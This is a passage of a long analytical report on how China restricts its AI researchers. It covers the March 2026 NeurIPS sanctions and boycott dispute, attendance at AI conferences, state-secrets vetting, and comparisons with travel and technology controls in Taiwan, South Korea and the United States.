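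### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

The best-documented dispute over attendance began with rules set by NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which is one of the most prestigious meetings in AI. It received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California and must obey American sanctions law wherever the conference takes place.

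In a handbook for authors published on 23 March 2026, the foundation said that American law prevented it from providing "services", including peer review and publication, to people and organisations under sanctions. The handbook referred to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which the US government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. NeurIPS had already refused papers from organisations on that list, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported.

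But the handbook also linked to a Treasury search tool that covers milder sanctions. The tool lists dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Authors reasonably concluded that NeurIPS would no longer accept papers from any of them.

The China Computer Federation, the main professional society for Chinese computer scientists, responded on 25 March by calling on researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any academic work for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule. Chinese universities use the catalogue in promotions and appraisals, so removal could have made a NeurIPS paper less useful to its author's career. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions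 policy* reports that the Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day and announced that it would take the conference off its own list.

On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the state-backed national body for scientists and engineers, then announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said that papers accepted by the conference that year would not count as "representative achievements" when scholars applied for CAST projects.

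NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. In an apology on their website, the organisers blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and wrote that they had never meant to go beyond their legal obligations (NeurIPS, 2026). The corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. It expressly allows papers from organisations listed in the database as "Non-SDN".

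This distinction decides whether Huawei can take part. A summary published with Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) places Huawei and several other Chinese companies on the SDN list, which appears to be a mistake. Huawei had previously sponsored NeurIPS, according to Reuters, and the conference could hardly have accepted its money while treating it as an SDN. Under the corrected policy, Huawei's researchers should be able to submit papers as before. Chinese entities that are on the SDN list, 873 by Global Times' count, remain excluded.

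The boycott probably hastened the apology, which came within hours of CAST's announcement. Chinese researchers had won a similar dispute in 2019, when the engineering society IEEE withdrew restrictions on Huawei staff after protests from China, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*. But researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had announced on 26 March that she would not review papers for NeurIPS, The Transmitter reports.

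#### A reply to sanctions

None of this was meant to protect Chinese secrets. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that a CAST commentary accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life and called open cooperation the only way to advance science. CAST may have had another motive, but its funding decisions fit the stated one. It offered to spend the funds on domestic conferences or on other international conferences that respected Chinese scholars' rights. An organisation trying to keep researchers' knowledge inside China would not have offered to pay for them to speak abroad.

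The Computer Federation also demanded that NeurIPS let every institution submit papers again. It was using a boycott to seek more Chinese participation in the conference.

The measures also affected different people from the travel controls. CAST's grants and project applications matter mostly to academics. Alibaba can pay for its engineers' flights, and those engineers may never apply for a CAST project. Funding would not help anyone whom officials had refused permission to travel.

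### Did CAST and the Federation change course?

CAST partly relented in a second notice, issued after the apology. It kept the ban on funding but said scholars could still attend at their own expense or with money from elsewhere. It also called submitting papers a legitimate academic right and said it would not interfere with submissions or attach any political or moral meaning to them. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a Taiwanese news report, reports these terms.

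Researchers with NeurIPS papers accepted in 2026 could apply to have them recognised after an assessment by the relevant national society. CAST's original statement had allowed for this, but the second notice set out a procedure. Earlier NeurIPS papers would count as usual, and CAST would decide later about those from 2027 onwards. CAST added that other institutions could make their own rules, so a university could be stricter.

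The Computer Federation's actions are less clear. It threatened to drop NeurIPS from the catalogue if the organisers did not correct the rule, and they corrected it two days later. An undated list on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, gives NeurIPS 2026 the Federation's top rank, A. That suggests the Federation did not carry out its threat, but the list may predate the dispute. There has been no report of the Federation formally withdrawing its call for a boycott.

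Some researchers stayed away even though CAST had said they were free to submit. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the NeurIPS review process told The Wire China in April that many of his peers would not submit papers. They feared that others in China would see submitting as "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers. Another researcher, at a Chinese university, was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked for different institutions and companies with their own constraints.

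The dispute also reached company researchers. According to Caixin's summary, two at Tencent, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, turned down senior roles at the conference. The summary does not establish whether Tencent asked them to or they were protesting on their own account. The NeurIPS website still lists a researcher from Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate in Hangzhou, on the organising committee, but committee members can do much of their work without travelling.

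The Wire China found that CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make the events more competitive. If this effort succeeds, more researchers may choose to present their work in China, which would make it harder to tell whether a fall in attendance abroad is due to restrictions.

### What the conference figures show

Papers are much easier to count than people. These are the main figures for three conferences in 2026.

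| Conference | Papers from China | People from China |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, Rio de Janeiro, April | 43.7% of accepted papers (mainland institutions) | No count reported |
| IJCAI, Bremen, August | Over 4,000 submissions, more than 60% of the total; 541 accepted | 669 registered, 26% of the total; actual turnout not counted |
| NeurIPS, Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, December | No national breakdown reported | Not yet known |

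The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which ranks alongside NeurIPS, accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, according to ICLR (2026). The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reports an analysis by Dmytro Lopushanskyy, who found that mainland China had overtaken the United States, whose share was 31.9 per cent. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together produced 447 papers, or about one in twelve of those accepted.

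American institutions still led among the roughly 4 per cent of papers chosen for a talk, with about 40 per cent of author affiliations against China's 30 per cent, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026).

The 447 papers are good evidence that large Chinese companies had not stopped publishing, but almost no evidence of whether their researchers could travel. A company can let its staff write a paper but keep them at home while a co-author in another country presents it. Researchers had also submitted these papers months before April, and Bloomberg did not report the approval rule until late May.

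#### Visa refusals in Guangzhou

The only figures on participants come from IJCAI, a long-established conference covering all of AI. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reported from the closing session in Bremen that 669 people had registered from China, two more than from Germany, but its reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than that number implied (雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*).

An Bo, a senior member of the programme committee, told the reporter that much of the shortfall was due to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had turned down many applicants. The organisers are considering ways to help Chinese authors take part in the 2027 conference in Kyoto.

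The gap between 60 per cent of submissions and 26 per cent of registrations is a poor measure of absence. IJCAI rejected most of the Chinese submissions, so their authors had less reason to go. The 669 registrations amount to more than one for each of the 541 accepted papers. However, conferences commonly require an author to register even if nobody can travel, so some of the 669 registrants may never have expected to reach Bremen.

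Based on An Bo's account, visa problems are the most likely explanation for many of the absences. But the account doesn't rule out travel controls, because a researcher whose employer or local officials had already refused permission to travel would have had little reason to apply for a German visa.

The IJCAI figures also raise doubts about how much a boycott by the Computer Federation could achieve. The Federation had downgraded IJCAI from rank A to rank B, which should have made the conference less attractive to Chinese academics, yet they sent more than 4,000 papers. 雷峰网 concluded that the rankings may have less influence than people think. But some authors may have submitted before they knew about the change.

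#### NeurIPS in Sydney

NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. All three cities are in the United States or allied countries, so the 2025 advice covers them. Attendance there could therefore be more revealing than attendance in Rio, if someone records it. NeurIPS's October newsletter gives no figures by country.

China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China. AI World also reports that one of that year's three best papers came from a team led by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen.

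If Chinese submissions fell for 2026, the boycott would be a more obvious explanation than the travel controls. The deadline was in early May, after the sanctions dispute and about three weeks before Bloomberg's report, though some researchers may already have known privately that they needed permission to travel.

Attendance is more useful evidence, but all four causes could affect it. For example, American visa restrictions on Chinese scientists make it difficult for many of them to attend in Atlanta. Because there are three sites, a smaller Chinese presence in Sydney could also mean that authors went to Paris instead.

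Counts of Chinese attendees at foreign conferences would probably not show whether leading researchers are being kept home. Officials reportedly decide whom to restrict one by one, and NeurIPS attracts tens of thousands of researchers. If officials kept 50 leading engineers at home and let every doctoral student go, the size of the Chinese delegation would barely change.

Nobody has published a list of researchers from Alibaba, DeepSeek or similar companies who have spoken abroad since May 2026, though names would be more informative. Liu Tie-Yan, the most prominent speaker from China at this year's NeurIPS, does not work for a company. He is the first person from a mainland university or research institute invited to give one of the main talks, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). The conference still invites speakers from China, but his invitation doesn't show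 whether a leading engineer at Qwen could accept one.

Even if a list of speakers showed that Chinese researchers were absent, company secrecy could be the reason. Alibaba might not want to send an engineer who could be asked about unpublished training methods, especially now that an answer might count as a technology export. Its managers could decide this without consulting any official. If a co-author from Singapore gave the talk instead, the programme would still list the paper under Alibaba's name, and the audience could not tell why the engineer had stayed in Hangzhou.

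## How are staff screened for security?

China vets people before they start jobs that involve state secrets, under public and fairly detailed rules. But the published reports about DeepSeek and Alibaba contain no good evidence that either company puts its model researchers through this system, or through systematic security vetting of its own. The reports describe travel limits, which managers or officials can impose without a background check.

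### Vetting under the State Secrets Law

The national legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May. The State Council's implementing regulations, Order No. 786, followed in September. Under Article 2 of the law, a state secret is a matter affecting national security or interests that an authority has classified through a legal procedure and that, for a limited time, only a limited group may know. Article 13 includes science and technology among the possible subjects. The three levels of classification normally last up to 30, 20 and 10 years.

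Under the law, people whose posts involve such material are secret-bearing personnel (涉密人员). Article 43 sorts them into core, important and general grades, according to how deeply their work involves secrets. The grade can greatly affect their freedom to travel. For example, core staff at the state surveying institute mentioned earlier generally may not take private trips abroad.

Under Article 50 of the regulations, the employer's personnel department screens candidates before they are appointed. Candidates must answer truthfully. Former employers, universities and people where the candidate lives have to help if asked, and the department can call on the police or state security when necessary. Candidates who fail cannot take the post, and those who pass face periodic reviews.

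The law requires "good political quality and conduct", but neither text lists the screening questions or the grounds for failing, so candidates cannot tell from them whether, for example, having a relative in the United States would count against them.

Successful candidates go through secrecy training and sign an undertaking. From then on they need approval to leave China. Article 45 forbids the authorities to approve a trip they think would endanger national security or cause major losses to the country's interests. The personnel department and the secrecy office both give an opinion before the application goes to the decision-maker. This procedure suits public institutes better than private companies, because a public institute has a superior body to ask. Travellers also need secrecy training for the trip and must report on what happened abroad.

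An employee who leaves the post has a final interview, signs another undertaking, returns classified material and loses access to classified systems. The employer then sets a restricted period (脱密期), during which the person may not take a job or travel abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. Neither text specifies how long this period lasts. The person must still keep the secrets after it ends. If someone quits without permission, the employer must report them to the secrecy authorities.

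Article 43 protects the staff's lawful rights and entitles them to benefits or compensation if secrecy duties restrict those rights.

### How a private AI company could come under the system

The law applies to private companies that do classified work. Companies need a formal secrecy qualification from the authorities for some kinds of work, including weapons research and building classified computer systems. For other classified contracts, the agency placing the order checks that the company can protect secrets and signs a confidentiality agreement with it.

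If a defence institute hired a private laboratory to adapt a language model for use with classified documents, Article 47 of the regulations would require the laboratory to have existed for at least a year, with no criminal record and no leak in the past twelve months. Everyone on the classified work would normally have to be a Chinese citizen. The laboratory would identify the posts that gave access to secrets and vet the people in them. Staff training its general models would need no vetting, as long as they never saw the classified material.

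Keeping the two groups apart could be hard. Article 18 of the regulations extends a state secret's classification to work that summarises, combines or elaborates on it. A model trained on classified documents can sometimes reproduce parts of them, so its weights might become classified too, and any engineer with access to the weights would then need vetting. The article does not mention AI models, so this is an inference from a general rule.

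Government use of a company's model is weak evidence that the company's staff have security clearance. The Decoder reported that local governments use DeepSeek's models, but an agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without sharing any information with DeepSeek's engineers.

A laboratory could also hire someone who is already bound by the rules. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency, addressed a notice to one such group, "secret-bearing graduate students", who take part directly in classified projects or handle a fairly large number of state secrets in their studies. One of them might join a private AI company while still in a restricted period from the university, if the rules allowed it, though the Nanjing aeronautics university's rules generally would not.

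### Do model researchers hold state secrets?

According to the explanation Firstpost relayed, DeepSeek had travel limits because its researchers' information could be a trade secret or even a state secret, two categories that work quite differently.

| | State secret | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret | A decision by a body with the power to classify | The information has commercial value, is not public, and its owner protects it |
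| Whose interests it protects | The country's | The company's |
| How long it lasts | Normally up to 10, 20 or 30 years, by level | As long as it stays confidential and valuable |
| Do people who know it need approval to go abroad? | Yes, if they hold a secret-bearing post | Not for that reason alone, though an employer may ask for it |
| Possible example at an AI company | A model adapted under a classified defence contract | An unpublished method for preparing training data |

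A third category, work secrets, consists of unclassified matters whose release would still cause a public body some harm. These rules apply mainly to government staff, according to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*

DeepSeek's researchers almost certainly know trade secrets, such as which training runs failed and how the team prepared its data. A competitor would pay well for either. Methods the company has already described in its papers are no longer trade secrets.

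It is much less clear that they know state secrets. Only central, provincial and city-level authorities, and organisations they authorise, can normally classify information. They use detailed lists of subjects, which Article 15 of the law makes available only "within the relevant scope", so outsiders cannot check what the lists contain on AI. The procedure is also meant for secrets that arise in the work of government bodies and other organisations handling classified matters, so it is not well suited to a training method that a private company invented with its own money. It would be better suited to a method the company developed under a classified contract.

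If an authority had classified part of DeepSeek's work, the researchers should have known. Classified documents carry a mark, and where marking is impossible, the authority must notify the people concerned in writing. DeepSeek would also have had to vet the researchers, and Article 45 would have required them to get approval before going abroad. That requirement would give the company's travel limits a firmer legal basis than a general fear of leaks. The report that the information "could" be secret suggests that nobody had taken these steps, though the wording is a journalist's paraphrase of anonymous sources.

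DeepSeek's managers still had reason to worry. In a leak investigation, the secrecy authorities decide whether the information was a state secret and at what level, and an executive could not be sure beforehand what they would decide. A researcher could also be in serious trouble under the Counter-Espionage Law for passing a foreign organisation sensitive material that was not a state secret.

### Evidence from the AI companies

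Other outlets' accounts of The Information's report on DeepSeek don't mention background checks, security clearances or questions about relatives abroad. Bloomberg's two articles, published in The Straits Times and The Business Times, don't mention them either. The Next Web's account of passports being surrendered across the industry is doubtful, and it is weak evidence that other companies have jobs that involve access to secrets.

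Companies may well run checks that nobody has reported. Many employers look into applicants' backgrounds, and a personnel department could add questions about foreign ties without attracting much attention. Journalists are more likely to cover confiscated passports than questions like these.

Luo Fuli moved from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, and Lin Junyang moved from Alibaba to his own laboratory. These moves suggest that senior model researchers were not under strict secrecy rules, since a long restricted period would have made such moves difficult. However, an employer can set a short restricted period, and the rules do not forbid every new job, so the two cases prove little about their colleagues.

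If an AI company's job advertisements asked for Chinese nationality and consent to a secrecy review, the company would probably be hiring for classified work, since the regulations normally require both for such work. A secrecy qualification would be stronger evidence, because the authorities would have reviewed the company itself. Even then, the vetted staff might be a small team that serves government customers and has no part in training the company's main models.

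State security officers could brief an AI company's staff without vetting any of them. The Ministry of State Security's 2021 rules on counter-espionage precautions require every company to educate its employees about national security and organise them to guard against spying. State security offices guide and inspect this work. They also draw up lists of key organisations for counter-espionage work, with help from industry regulators. A leading AI laboratory would be an obvious candidate for such a list, and its engineers might then hear from state security fairly often.

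The lawyers Song and Guan recommend that companies check staff before they travel abroad. Companies would separate core technical staff and people on sensitive projects from those travelling on routine business, and limit what each group may discuss abroad. Song and Guan name AI among the fields that need particular care. The checks would assess what employees know and where they are going, without having to assess their loyalty.

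### Trusted people and important people

Secrecy vetting is supposed to establish whether someone can be trusted with secrets. For the travel list that Bloomberg reported, officials assess how important the person is to the country. The two assessments can produce very different results for the same person.

A clerk who files the paperwork for a company's defence contracts needs vetting and approval to go abroad, although no foreign laboratory would want to hire him. An engineer who designs the company's training methods but has never seen classified material needs no vetting under the State Secrets Law, yet she could be near the top of the travel list. A spotless record would help the clerk get his job, but it would not obviously get the engineer off the list, because she is important for her skills.

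On paper, the clerk also has better terms than people on the travel list. He knew about the restrictions when he signed the undertaking, he can claim compensation, and his travel limits should end some time after he leaves the post. Nobody has reported comparable terms for people on the list. The secrecy law doesn't require his wife and children to get permission to travel, since Article 45 applies only to him, so the family restrictions that Bloomberg reported in September 2026 must have another basis.

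Officials may use both methods on the same people. They might vet a researcher because she is important, or add her to the travel list after she joins a classified project. But being on the list is not evidence that she has access to state secrets.

### Warnings from the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security often publishes warnings about foreign spies, and several in 2026 dealt with job offers or technology. On 10 May it told people in secret-bearing posts to beware of "high-paying employers", overly helpful friends and new lovers, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The ministry said an agent may pose as a colleague or a senior figure in the same field, exchange information until the target trusts them, and then ask for documents. If the target refuses, the agent may threaten to reveal something private. The ministry told staff to turn down work offered through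 irregular channels and to verify who was making an offer through official channels.

A week later, the ministry said in a notice that foreign intelligence agencies were trying to steal core technology and sensitive data in strategic industries, including AI, advanced chips and rare earths, 聯合新聞網 reported. It complained that some organisations handling secrets still thought secrecy meant locking up papers, and did not understand the risks of cloud storage. It also held the heads of companies and government bodies primarily responsible for preventing leaks. Bloomberg's report on travel approvals appeared nine days after the notice. The same concern could be behind both the notice and the travel approvals, but the notice did not mention travel controls.

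In June the ministry warned developers that grey-market services relaying requests to foreign AI models could lead to privacy breaches and illicit trading in data, according to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*.

The notice to graduate students, published later that month, has the most practical advice for a researcher changing jobs. The ministry told students to remove classified details from their CVs and portfolios, not to use classified projects to impress an employer, and not to reveal a previous employer's internal information in an interview. The advice isn't limited to foreign employers, so it would also apply to an interview at Alibaba.

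The ministry's public cases are weak evidence of how often foreign agencies approach AI researchers. On 26 November it described three, which 每经网, a Chinese business news site, republished from state television. One man photographed a military site for a woman he had met online. An unemployed man accepted an offer of 500 yuan (about $70) a time to photograph military sites and roads near the border. In the third case, an online acquaintance asked a taxi driver to fetch a laptop from a secret facility. Guards stopped the driver at the entrance, and he reported the request to state security.

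None of the three worked in technology. An AI researcher would find it harder to tell a spy from a recruiter, because a genuine recruiter from an American laboratory might also strike up a friendly conversation at a conference, promise a very high salary and ask detailed questions about the researcher's current work.

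## Do other industries and other countries restrict their experts in the same way?

Chinese officials reportedly began listing rare-earth specialists and collecting some of their passports almost a year before Bloomberg reported the approval rule for AI staff. Outside China, the closest match is Taiwan, where people who work on certain state-funded technologies need permission to visit mainland China. South Korea and the United States mainly control what experts may share and whom they may work for, although Americans with security clearances must also report foreign trips.

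### Rare-earth specialists

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Magnets made from them go into cars, wind turbines, drones and fighter jets, and China produces about 90 per cent of those magnets.

On 25 June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical specialists. The lists had to include each person's field of expertise, education, research experience and personal details, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*. TipRanks' *China asks rare-earth companies for information on experts, WSJ reports* says the ministry wanted a formal catalogue of Chinese nationals with this expertise so that it could make sure they did not go abroad and reveal secrets.

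The Journal also reported that some specialists had to hand over their passports to their employers or local authorities, but only one source said so, according to Newser's *China Tightens Grip on Its Rare Earth Know-How*. The opening of TrendForce's *China's New Rare Earth Rules Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel* makes this sound like a rule for the whole industry, which goes further than the other summaries. Trivium China's *MofCom's making a REE expert list, and checking it twice* (2025) notes that all of the Journal's sources were anonymous people in the industry. The evidence is therefore about as strong as the evidence about AI researchers.

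TrendForce adds that the lists covered both people who process the raw material and people who turn it into magnets. State-owned groups dominate Chinese mining and refining, but many magnet makers are private. The ministry's request therefore probably reached private companies well before May 2026, when Bloomberg called it unusual for travel restrictions to extend to private firms. The request is only a partial precedent, because nobody has reported that every specialist on the lists needs approval to travel, though those who handed in their passports would need it in practice.

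No one has reported how officials choose which people at AI companies to restrict, but the rare-earth case suggests how they might do it. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) asked rare-earth companies who their experts were. It could send the same request to Alibaba or DeepSeek, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

The published law applies more clearly to rare-earth engineers than to AI researchers. In December 2023 China added the technology for making rare-earth metals and magnets to its list of technologies banned from export, according to Caixin's *China Bans Export of Rare-Earth Processing Technologies* (2023). Article 13 of Order No. 837, issued in 2026, prohibits moving export-banned technology by posting staff overseas, so it should apply to a company that sends engineers to set up a magnet factory in Vietnam. It would not apply to most advanced AI models, because the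 government proposes to restrict their export but not to ban it.

In October 2025 MOFCOM went further and forbade Chinese citizens to give substantial help to rare-earth mining, refining or magnet production abroad without permission, even if no Chinese company had sent them. The following month China suspended the wider package of export controls that contained this rule. The suspension was due to run until 10 November 2026, according to *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article from a Japanese software company that sells export-control tools. Four days before that date, Hamamoto had found no notice of an extension.

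### Chip and factory engineers

There is less reporting on chip engineers. Bloomberg's September 2026 article on families included the relatives of some chip executives. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret project in Shenzhen to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Some recruits there worked under false names, and Huawei staff on chip teams often slept at work during the week. These conditions are strict, but they concern workplace secrecy and do not show that the engineers needed permission to go abroad.

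The best-known case involving factory engineers is in India. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, had sent home more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians from its Indian plants. Bloomberg also reported that Chinese officials had verbally encouraged agencies and local governments earlier that year to limit transfers of technology and equipment to India and South-East Asia. Foxconn did not explain the recall, so its connection to the officials' guidance is an inference.

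If officials did cause it, they were controlling where a company could post its staff. A technician who came home from Tamil Nadu could presumably still go back on holiday. The aim would also have been different. Running an iPhone assembly line takes skill and experience but involves few secrets of the kind an AI laboratory has. Keeping technicians at home would slow the growth of rival factories and help keep manufacturing jobs in China.

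### Taiwan's approval rule

Taiwan's rule covers people in technology who may never have held a government post. Article 9 of its Cross-Strait Act, the law on relations with the mainland, requires people to get approval to travel there if their work on "national core key technologies" receives enough government money. They still need approval for three years after they leave the job or the funding ends. The legislature passed the rule in May 2022, and it took effect on 28 April 2023 (Taiwan News, 2023).

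To meet the threshold in a separate regulation, *政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*, a project must have produced, or be expected to produce, a technology on the government's published list, and more than half of its budget must come from public bodies. DIGITIMES gives the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large state-backed laboratory, and the Taiwan Space Agency as examples of organisations whose staff the rule may cover.

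For such a chip project at the institute, the funding body would first convene at least five experts to decide whether the technology is on the list, and invite the project leader to explain the work. If they decided that it was, the institute would name the project leader and everyone who can learn the technical secrets. The funding body would then send those names to the immigration agency and tell the people concerned.

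If the researcher then wants to attend a conference in Shanghai, she has to apply at least seven working days ahead under Taiwan's permit regulation for travel to the mainland, which the interior ministry last amended in December 2025. The funding body comments on her application, and the interior ministry then decides together with the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies.

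The regulation allows current staff only a few reasons for going to the mainland: work-related meetings, changing planes, visiting a seriously ill relative, or having close family registered as residents there. Current staff can't go as tourists. Someone who has left the project may apply to do so, but still needs approval during the three-year period.

Under operating rules in force since January 2026, the immigration agency sends the names of listed people to airports and ports, where officers must stop them from boarding a flight or ship to the mainland without approval. Travelling there through a third place, such as Tokyo, is also an offence, according to the notes on the application form. The fine for an unapproved visit is between NT$2 million and NT$10 million (roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000).

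Within seven working days of coming home, she must report on another form whether anyone tried to get secrets out of her, questioned her about her job, offered her gifts or a position, or wanted to stay in touch. The state surveying institute in Beijing similarly asks its staff about attempts to recruit them.

But Taiwan's rule leaves out many people whom China's reported rule for AI staff would cover. An engineer at the chipmaker TSMC who works on an advanced process funded by the company does not need the board's approval, however valuable her knowledge is. She could still go to prison for passing the company's secrets to China. If the government paid for more than half of her project, she would need approval even though her employer is private.

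The threshold is this high, according to the notes to the funding regulation, because the constitution protects freedom of movement, so the government has to choose the least intrusive way of protecting the technology. People must be able to understand the test and foresee how it will apply to them, and courts must be able to review it. The permit regulation has no appeal procedure of its own, so a researcher would have to challenge a refusal through Taiwan's general procedure for contesting official decisions.

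Even so, the controls are growing. The list has grown from 22 technologies in December 2023 to 42 now. In November 2026 the government proposed adding four more, including the high-end substrates on which manufacturers mount AI chips, according to UDN's *國家核心關鍵技術擴至46項 高階AI晶片載板、無人機飛控技術入列*. In December 2025 the cabinet also approved a bill that would require legislators to get permission to visit China, according to Taipei Times (2025).

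### South Korea relies on employers

South Korea protects some of the same industries as Taiwan, but mainly through companies. Its industry minister designates "national core technologies", which the law firm Shin & Kim (2025) describes as those whose leak abroad could seriously damage national security or the economy. The main law aims to stop vital technology from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023).

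A company that holds a core technology must protect it, including by signing confidentiality agreements with the specialists who handle it and tracking their job changes. The rules apply even if the company is private or paid for the research itself, so they can cover engineers at Samsung or the memory-chip maker SK Hynix.

A second law, the 2022 act on high-tech strategic industries, gives companies more control over key staff. A company can designate specialists and agree with them on a period during which they will not join a foreign competitor. If it fears a leak, it can ask the industry ministry for records of when a specialist left and entered the country.

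This lets an employer discover that a former engineer has been flying to Shanghai every month, but not prevent her from going. She doesn't need official permission to travel for a holiday or a conference. If she objects to the limits on her next job, she can argue in court that the contract is unfair, a more familiar kind of dispute than a challenge to a security ministry.

Companies can no longer avoid the duties simply by not asking whether they apply. Since July 2025, the ministry has been able to tell a company that appears to hold a core technology to apply for a formal ruling, according to Shin & Kim's note on the revised decree.

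### Clearances and "deemed exports" in the United States

In the United States, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, requires people with access to classified information, including AI researchers, to submit an itinerary before private trips abroad and, in general, to get approval. An agency can refuse if it considers the trip too dangerous for the person or for the information. Someone who goes anyway may lose their security clearance, and often their job with it, but border officers do not enforce the refusal.

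These rules apply to private contractors' employees as well as civil servants. The closest Chinese equivalent is the State Secrets Law, which also requires people in jobs that involve state secrets to get approval before going abroad. No published American rule requires this of an AI researcher without a clearance, even if she leads the training of a company's best model.

"Deemed export" rules instead cover sharing technology with foreigners who are already in the country. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, Hamamoto explains. Even a conversation can count as an export. The rules exempt foreigners with permanent residence in the United States and do not cover fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish.

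Under deemed-export rules, an American chip design company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can join a particular project. The engineer's nationality may also determine which files he can open at work. These rules can limit a foreign expert's career quite severely, but they don't restrict his travel.

The United States has also restricted what its own experts may do abroad. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence. Some had to stop working for Chinese customers or employers almost immediately. Like China's suspended ban on helping foreign rare-earth producers, the rule forbids the work but does not restrict travel.

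Hamamoto compares Chinese, American and Japanese export-control rules and finds that, of the three countries, only China uses them to control the departure of the person who holds the technology. Taiwan's immigration officers also stop listed technologists from boarding, but only for one destination.

### The rules compared

| | Who is covered | Published? | Consent or report? | Is private work enough? | Relatives covered? | Can the person appeal? |
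|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI staff | People whom officials consider critical to the country | No | Consent for every foreign trip | Yes | Some | No route reported |
| China: rare earths | Technical specialists on company lists | No | Some must hand in passports | Probably | None reported | No route reported |
| Taiwan | People who know the secrets of listed technologies developed mostly with public money | Yes | Consent for mainland China, then a report | Only with majority public funding | No | Yes, under general law |
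| South Korea | Specialists who handle designated technologies | Yes | Neither for travel; contracts may limit job moves | Yes | No | Contract disputes go to court |
| US: clearances | People with access to classified information | Yes | Report beforehand, generally with consent | Only with a clearance | No | Yes, against losing the clearance |
| US: deemed exports | Foreign nationals who would receive controlled technology | Yes | Neither for travel; the employer may need a licence | Yes | No | The employer can appeal against a refused licence |

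None of the foreign systems requires a spouse or child to get permission to travel. In Taiwan, having close family on the mainland can even be a reason to allow a researcher to travel, although the regulation excludes people who do defence or secret research. The family restrictions have a closer precedent in China's own state sector.

Taiwan and South Korea publish their restrictions, so people can consider them in advance. A Taiwanese professor who often visits Shanghai can check the list and decide whether a government grant is worth the restrictions, and a Korean engineer can read the limits on her next job before she signs. A Chinese AI engineer may not learn that she is important enough to need permission until an official tells her.

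But published rules can be strict. Taiwan's rules ban current project staff from visiting the mainland as tourists, whereas nobody has reported that China refuses its AI researchers permission for holidays.

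## Do the controls keep talent in China, and what do they cost?

More and more Chinese AI researchers were choosing to stay in China years before officials reportedly began requiring some of them to get permission to travel. No public data yet show whether that requirement has kept anyone else in China. Its drawbacks are also mostly predicted rather than observed, although a few Chinese entrepreneurs abroad have already given the controls as a reason for not going home.

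### The researchers who had already left

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

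The 100 came from an earlier study by the Paulson Institute, which sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies, 40 are professors and six are finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. They stayed through visa delays, the pandemic and a series of American prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed.

The sample is small, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. More importantly, all 100 people were already outside China, so exit rules could not have kept them there. The study therefore can't show what talented engineers still in China would do if they were free to leave.

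The ten who went back were disproportionately influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, one of the founders, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A government trying to keep talent therefore has reason to care about a handful of people, even if the overall trend is in its favour.

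### What the ratio of 30 to 1 counts

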